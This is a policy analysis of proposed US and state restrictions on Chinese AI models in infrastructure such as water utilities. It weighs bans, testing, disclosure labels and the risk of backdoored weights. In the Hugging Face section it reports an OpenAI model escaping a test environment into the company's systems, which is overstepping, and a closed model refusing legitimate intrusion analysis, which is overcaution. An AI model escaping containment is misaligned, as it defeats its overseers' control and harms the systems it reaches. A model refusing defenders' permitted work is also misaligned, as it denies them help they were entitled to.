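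The department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans may not supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. In 2025 officials considered adding several Chinese AI developers, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), whose source said a listing would effectively cut off American access to their models. That seems doubtful for downloaded weights, since American companies still run the GLM models even though their developer, Zhipu, is already on the list. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it "puzzling" to use export controls against something that American companies import. A listing might still reduce use of the models by frightening customers and making it harder for them to pay the developer.

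### The plans of July and August 2026

Engadget (Cooper, 2026) relayed a CNBC report from early July that the government wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and its high scores and low price gave supporters of restriction new arguments. On 20 July, Axios reported that officials had considered several measures in 2025 but dropped them because colleagues feared stifling innovation. Besides the Entity List, these were a security advisory from the NSA and the White House cyber office, supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models, and an executive order on companies that host Chinese models in the United States.

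Under the draft executive order, American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. No host can honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor, so many would probably have stopped offering Chinese models. Customers could then have turned to the developers' own services in China, where their prompts would be more exposed.

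Some of the officials who opposed these measures had left by July, and a ban was gaining support again. One of Axios' sources described "slower and more durable" pressure through purchasing rules, threats of listing and public campaigns against American users. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, said officials could "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Utilities are among the country's most heavily regulated companies, so they would probably back off first.

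Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others supported a 24 July letter warning that broad controls would reduce competition (TechRepublic, *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*, 2026). Five days later Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about American companies "increasingly relying on Chinese AI models" (Cotton, 2026).

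In late August Trump banned the acquisition of some foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage power system. The White House cited the risk of backdoors that would give foreign governments remote access (Greig, *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns*, 2026). That concern applies much more to an inverter with a remote connection than to a downloaded model. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

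None of this had produced a general ban by the autumn. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, the separate complaint that Chinese companies train their models on American models' answers. On a different issue, a Commerce Department rule of 16 November restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

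The DeepSeek order may still influence private buyers. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected it to affect which models software firms and cloud providers choose.

### State laws

Virginia, Texas and New York restrict some Chinese AI too, but their bans cover government devices and networks rather than private operators.

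A broader Texas law, the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act of 2021, does bind private businesses, although it doesn't mention AI. It forbids them to sign agreements that give companies owned or based in China direct or remote access to, or control of, the power grid, water treatment plants and certain other infrastructure. An exception allows access for warranty and support. A Texas waterworks would probably break this law if it let an AI agent hosted in Hangzhou change its chlorine dose. It could run the same model on its own servers, because the developer would have no access.

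Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires an operator that lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as NIST's. The duty is the same for American and Chinese models. It leaves much to the operator's judgement, as the Czech risk analysis does, but Montana, unlike the Czech Republic, doesn't set the threat level for the operator.

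### A ban in sensitive functions

The strictest current proposal for private operators comes from a joint report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. One of its 12 recommendations is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from what Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, calls "sensitive critical infrastructure functions".

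The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI will be harder to remove, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

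The chairmen's investigation supports the point about hidden models. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) says the chairmen therefore also want an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product and their origins. Such a list seems useful even without a ban, because a water company can't assess an AI maintenance planner without knowing which model it uses.

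The comparison with Huawei is less convincing on the difficulty of replacement. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. It estimated that replacing one, which was part of a larger system, would take six months, but it could drop most of its other uses almost immediately. Replacing thousands of radios on masts is much harder. However, DoorDash is a technology company with many engineers, and a small waterworks might struggle to change a model that a contractor had built into its control software.

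The committees also accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models this way and, like DoorDash, has paid the Chinese developers nothing. To justify banning these copies from infrastructure, the committees have to rely on what the model itself might do. They argue that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may not detect, but research on backdoors supports this only as a possibility.

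The case for a ban depends heavily on what counts as a sensitive function. A ban on agents that can change pump settings would cover systems where a hidden fault could do serious harm, and few operators would have to replace anything yet. A ban on every use inside a water company would also stop it from using an offline copy of Qwen to summarise public planning documents, where the danger is slight.

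Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to save money up front. He exaggerates, but he points to a good reason for regulation. If a town loses its water supply, its homes, businesses and hospital suffer much of the harm, while the utility keeps all the savings from using a cheaper model. Without regulation, the utility may accept more risk than the town would.

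### Faster warnings and tests in the cloud

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, wants the government to find out more about the models. Its *Red Lines* (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release. CISA would issue cybersecurity alerts about the systems and set up a centre where companies could share information. The Energy Department would run a classified programme that attacks the models to find their weaknesses, and the Commerce Department would develop good practice for cloud companies that test models from untrusted developers.

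When CNAS published this in June, the government had assessed only three sets of Chinese models, each weeks or months after release. Companies can adopt a model within hours, so a warning may come after an operator has built the model into its systems. CNAS also argues that officials should judge a model by what it can do rather than by how far it trails American ones, since a model that can attack a power company is dangerous even if a better one exists.

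A 72-hour deadline is risky, though. CAISI took about three weeks to publish its tests of GLM-5.2. Japan's testers at first badly underrated GLM-5.3 because of their software settings, and a rushed assessment might have led operators to think a highly capable model was harmless. A deadline this short also leaves no time for a serious search for backdoors. The government could publish basic facts within three days, such as the licence and whether the files contain malware, and add security results once the testers trust them.

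CNAS also repeats CAISI's twelvefold hijacking figure for DeepSeek, although GLM-5.2 later did much better. Testing models promptly could therefore show that some Chinese models lack previously reported faults, as well as reveal new ones.

The cloud standard would help a utility that rents a Chinese model from an American cloud company, since the cloud company has more security staff than the utility. It would be voluntary, as a set of "best practices". Fedasiuk would go further and have the Commerce Department require models on American clouds to reach a minimum score on safety tests, which he says would implicitly exclude many Chinese models. He measures safety by how well a model resists jailbreaks, which mainly concern users with bad intentions, so a waterworks would also need a test of agent hijacking.

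### Disclosure of where the data goes

Fedasiuk's main answer to the danger of spying is that the Federal Trade Commission could require every AI service in the United States to disclose where it processes and stores users' data, and where people can access that data. He compares this disclosure to nutrition labels on food.

The last item matters most because, as the TikTok case showed, staff in one country can open data stored in another. A label that read "data stored in Frankfurt" could be true even if engineers in Hangzhou opened the files every day. A label that also named the countries from which staff had access would give a water company most of what it needs to choose a service. The label would also have to cover the planner that a software firm sells under its own name while sending each work order to China.

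Labels don't force anyone to change supplier. Fedasiuk accepts that they will "catch the negligent, not the indifferent", so he wants to ban federal contractors from using models that process data within an adversary's reach. A state regulator could impose the same ban on utilities for operational data, which would close the gap in the Justice Department's rule.

Disclosure also doesn't address the risk of poisoned weights. Fedasiuk suggests that the Commerce Department require public libraries such as Hugging Face to record where models came from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. He cites the security company Protect AI, which had found about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. Suspicious files aren't necessarily malicious. The count also wasn't limited to Chinese models, so a rule to scan every model makes more sense than one for Chinese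 models alone.

### Safety tests for every capable model

An article in Just Security, a legal and policy publication, proposes applying the same rule to models from every country. A highly capable model would have to pass tests for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. Regulators could later withdraw it if they found a new flaw. Chinese developers might object to submitting their models to an American agency, but China already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass a government review before they offer AI to the public there.

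The proposal would avoid some of the arbitrariness of a ban by nationality, and it would catch a dangerous American model. But it would leave open some of the questions that matter most to a water company. A model could pass all three tests and still run on servers in Hangzhou, where the authorities can demand the prompts, or contain a backdoor that the tests never triggered. The proposal would need a hijacking test for agents and a separate rule about access to data.

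The United States has been moving towards some form of review, but the government hasn't published its framework. In October 2026 it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A Chinese developer could hardly prepare for a review under an unpublished framework, and a utility couldn't learn much from the result.

### How the proposals affect each way of running a model

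The proposals differ most in how they treat a model on an American or European cloud and one on the operator's own disconnected servers.

| Measure | Developer's service in China | Chinese-owned cloud abroad | American or European cloud | Own disconnected servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department rule, now in force | Restricts bulk personal data | Usually the same | Applies if covered persons can see bulk data | No effect |
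| Ban in sensitive functions | Ends the use | Ends the use | Ends the use | Ends the use, but inspectors need access to check |
| Testing by cloud companies | No effect | Little effect unless the cloud follows American standards | Finds some faults before customers use the model | Helps only if the results are public |
| Disclosure of data access | Reveals that data goes to China | Reveals remote access, if the label covers it | Confirms who can read the data | Nothing to disclose |
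| Safety tests for all capable models | Can keep a failed model off the market | The same | The same | Can't recall copies already downloaded |

Only the ban on Chinese models in sensitive functions would reliably stop operators from using offline copies, but the evidence for a ban is weakest for those copies.

### Hugging Face and GLM 5.2

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team asked a closed American model, which the company has not named, to help analyse data from the intrusion. That model's safeguards classified the request as attempted hacking, and it refused. Just Security reports that Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2 on its own computers and successfully used it to analyse and respond to the intrusion.

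Defenders often need help with the same tasks as attackers. To find out what an intruder did, they may have to work through malicious code and stolen passwords, and a model can't easily distinguish their requests from an attacker's from the text alone. The permissiveness that CAISI had found in GLM-5.2 probably helped Hugging Face.

An offline model also kept the intrusion data inside the company. For a waterworks under attack, that could matter as much as the refusals, because the data might show which pumps the intruder could reach.

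This is one incident, and the company involved is in the business of distributing open models. Just Security doesn't report whether Hugging Face tried an American open-weight model, which would have offered the same privacy and might have refused fewer requests. The case is therefore better evidence for keeping a capable open-weight model ready than for choosing a Chinese one. American developers could also give vetted security teams a less restrictive version of their closed models, though a small utility would need that access before an attack starts.

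A ban without an emergency exception would have taken away the tool that worked. The House committees could avoid this by restricting Chinese models that control equipment and allowing isolated copies for security work.

### Price and the copies already in use

The lower price of Chinese models matters little to a water company that summarises a few logs a week, but a ban could raise the bill several times over for one that runs agents all day, or lead it to use them less. Small utilities have other urgent uses for the money. Attackers hit water utilities in at least 12 states in July 2026, according to Greig, and CISA later reported malicious activity aimed at more than 100 water systems exposed to the internet. Taking those systems off the internet would probably protect more towns than replacing an offline language model.

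The government also can't recall copies that companies have already downloaded, and regulators can't see which model runs on a disconnected server. Once a company has compressed a model or trained it further on its own data, even the model's origin is hard to establish (Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*).

This objection is strong against a general ban but weaker against one limited to infrastructure. A start-up can quietly keep a downloaded copy, but a power company has auditors, regulators and contracts that name its software, so most infrastructure operators would obey. Enforcement would be hardest where the operator doesn't know that a supplier's product contains a Chinese model, so the committees' ban would depend on their bill of materials.

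### American supply can stop too

Restricting Chinese models would make operators more dependent on American ones, and in June 2026 Washington showed that it could cut off access to those too. After Anthropic released its Fable model without a voluntary government test, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable or the related Mythos model. It lifted the controls after about three weeks, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). OpenAI also scaled back a release at the government's request, TechCentral.ie reports.

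The department treated access to a model as an export, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a novel position. Under such an order, a Canadian power company could lose access to its model overnight, and an American one might have to bar its foreign engineers from using the model. Keeping a tested replacement ready is therefore a precaution for American hosted models too. FDD, which supports tighter controls on China, says the sudden changes drove more American firms to use Chinese models.

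### Who would profit from a ban

Some American AI companies would gain customers if the government banned their cheapest competitors. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An Axios source said these companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. Axios didn't name the companies, and readers can't check the claim.

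OpenAI called for bans on some Chinese models in 2025, but in 2026 it joined Google, Amazon and 179 AI companies in urging officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign. It says it opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models and wants safety tests for all capable models, open and closed, along with measures against distillation. Just Security describes the measures against distillation as an indirect way to remove Anthropic's main open-source competitors.

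Opponents of restriction have money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon earn money by hosting open models. Microsoft was reportedly considering offering DeepSeek from its own American servers. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence from people with no financial stake, but they don't show whether a pump controller that uses a Chinese model is safe.

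### If Beijing cuts off supply

China might restrict its models before Washington does. In early July 2026, its Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones and some not yet public, Fortune (2026) reports. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when they are accessed through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

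If the final rules also stop developers from publishing the weights of their best models, foreign customers could still send prompts to China under the exclusion, but they could no longer download the newest models and keep their data in their own countries. The proposal may not go that far, since it is unclear whether publishing weights would count as deployment abroad.

Developers are already tightening their terms. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An operator that has already downloaded a model can normally keep using it under the old licence. It would miss later improvements and security fixes, but its operations could continue.
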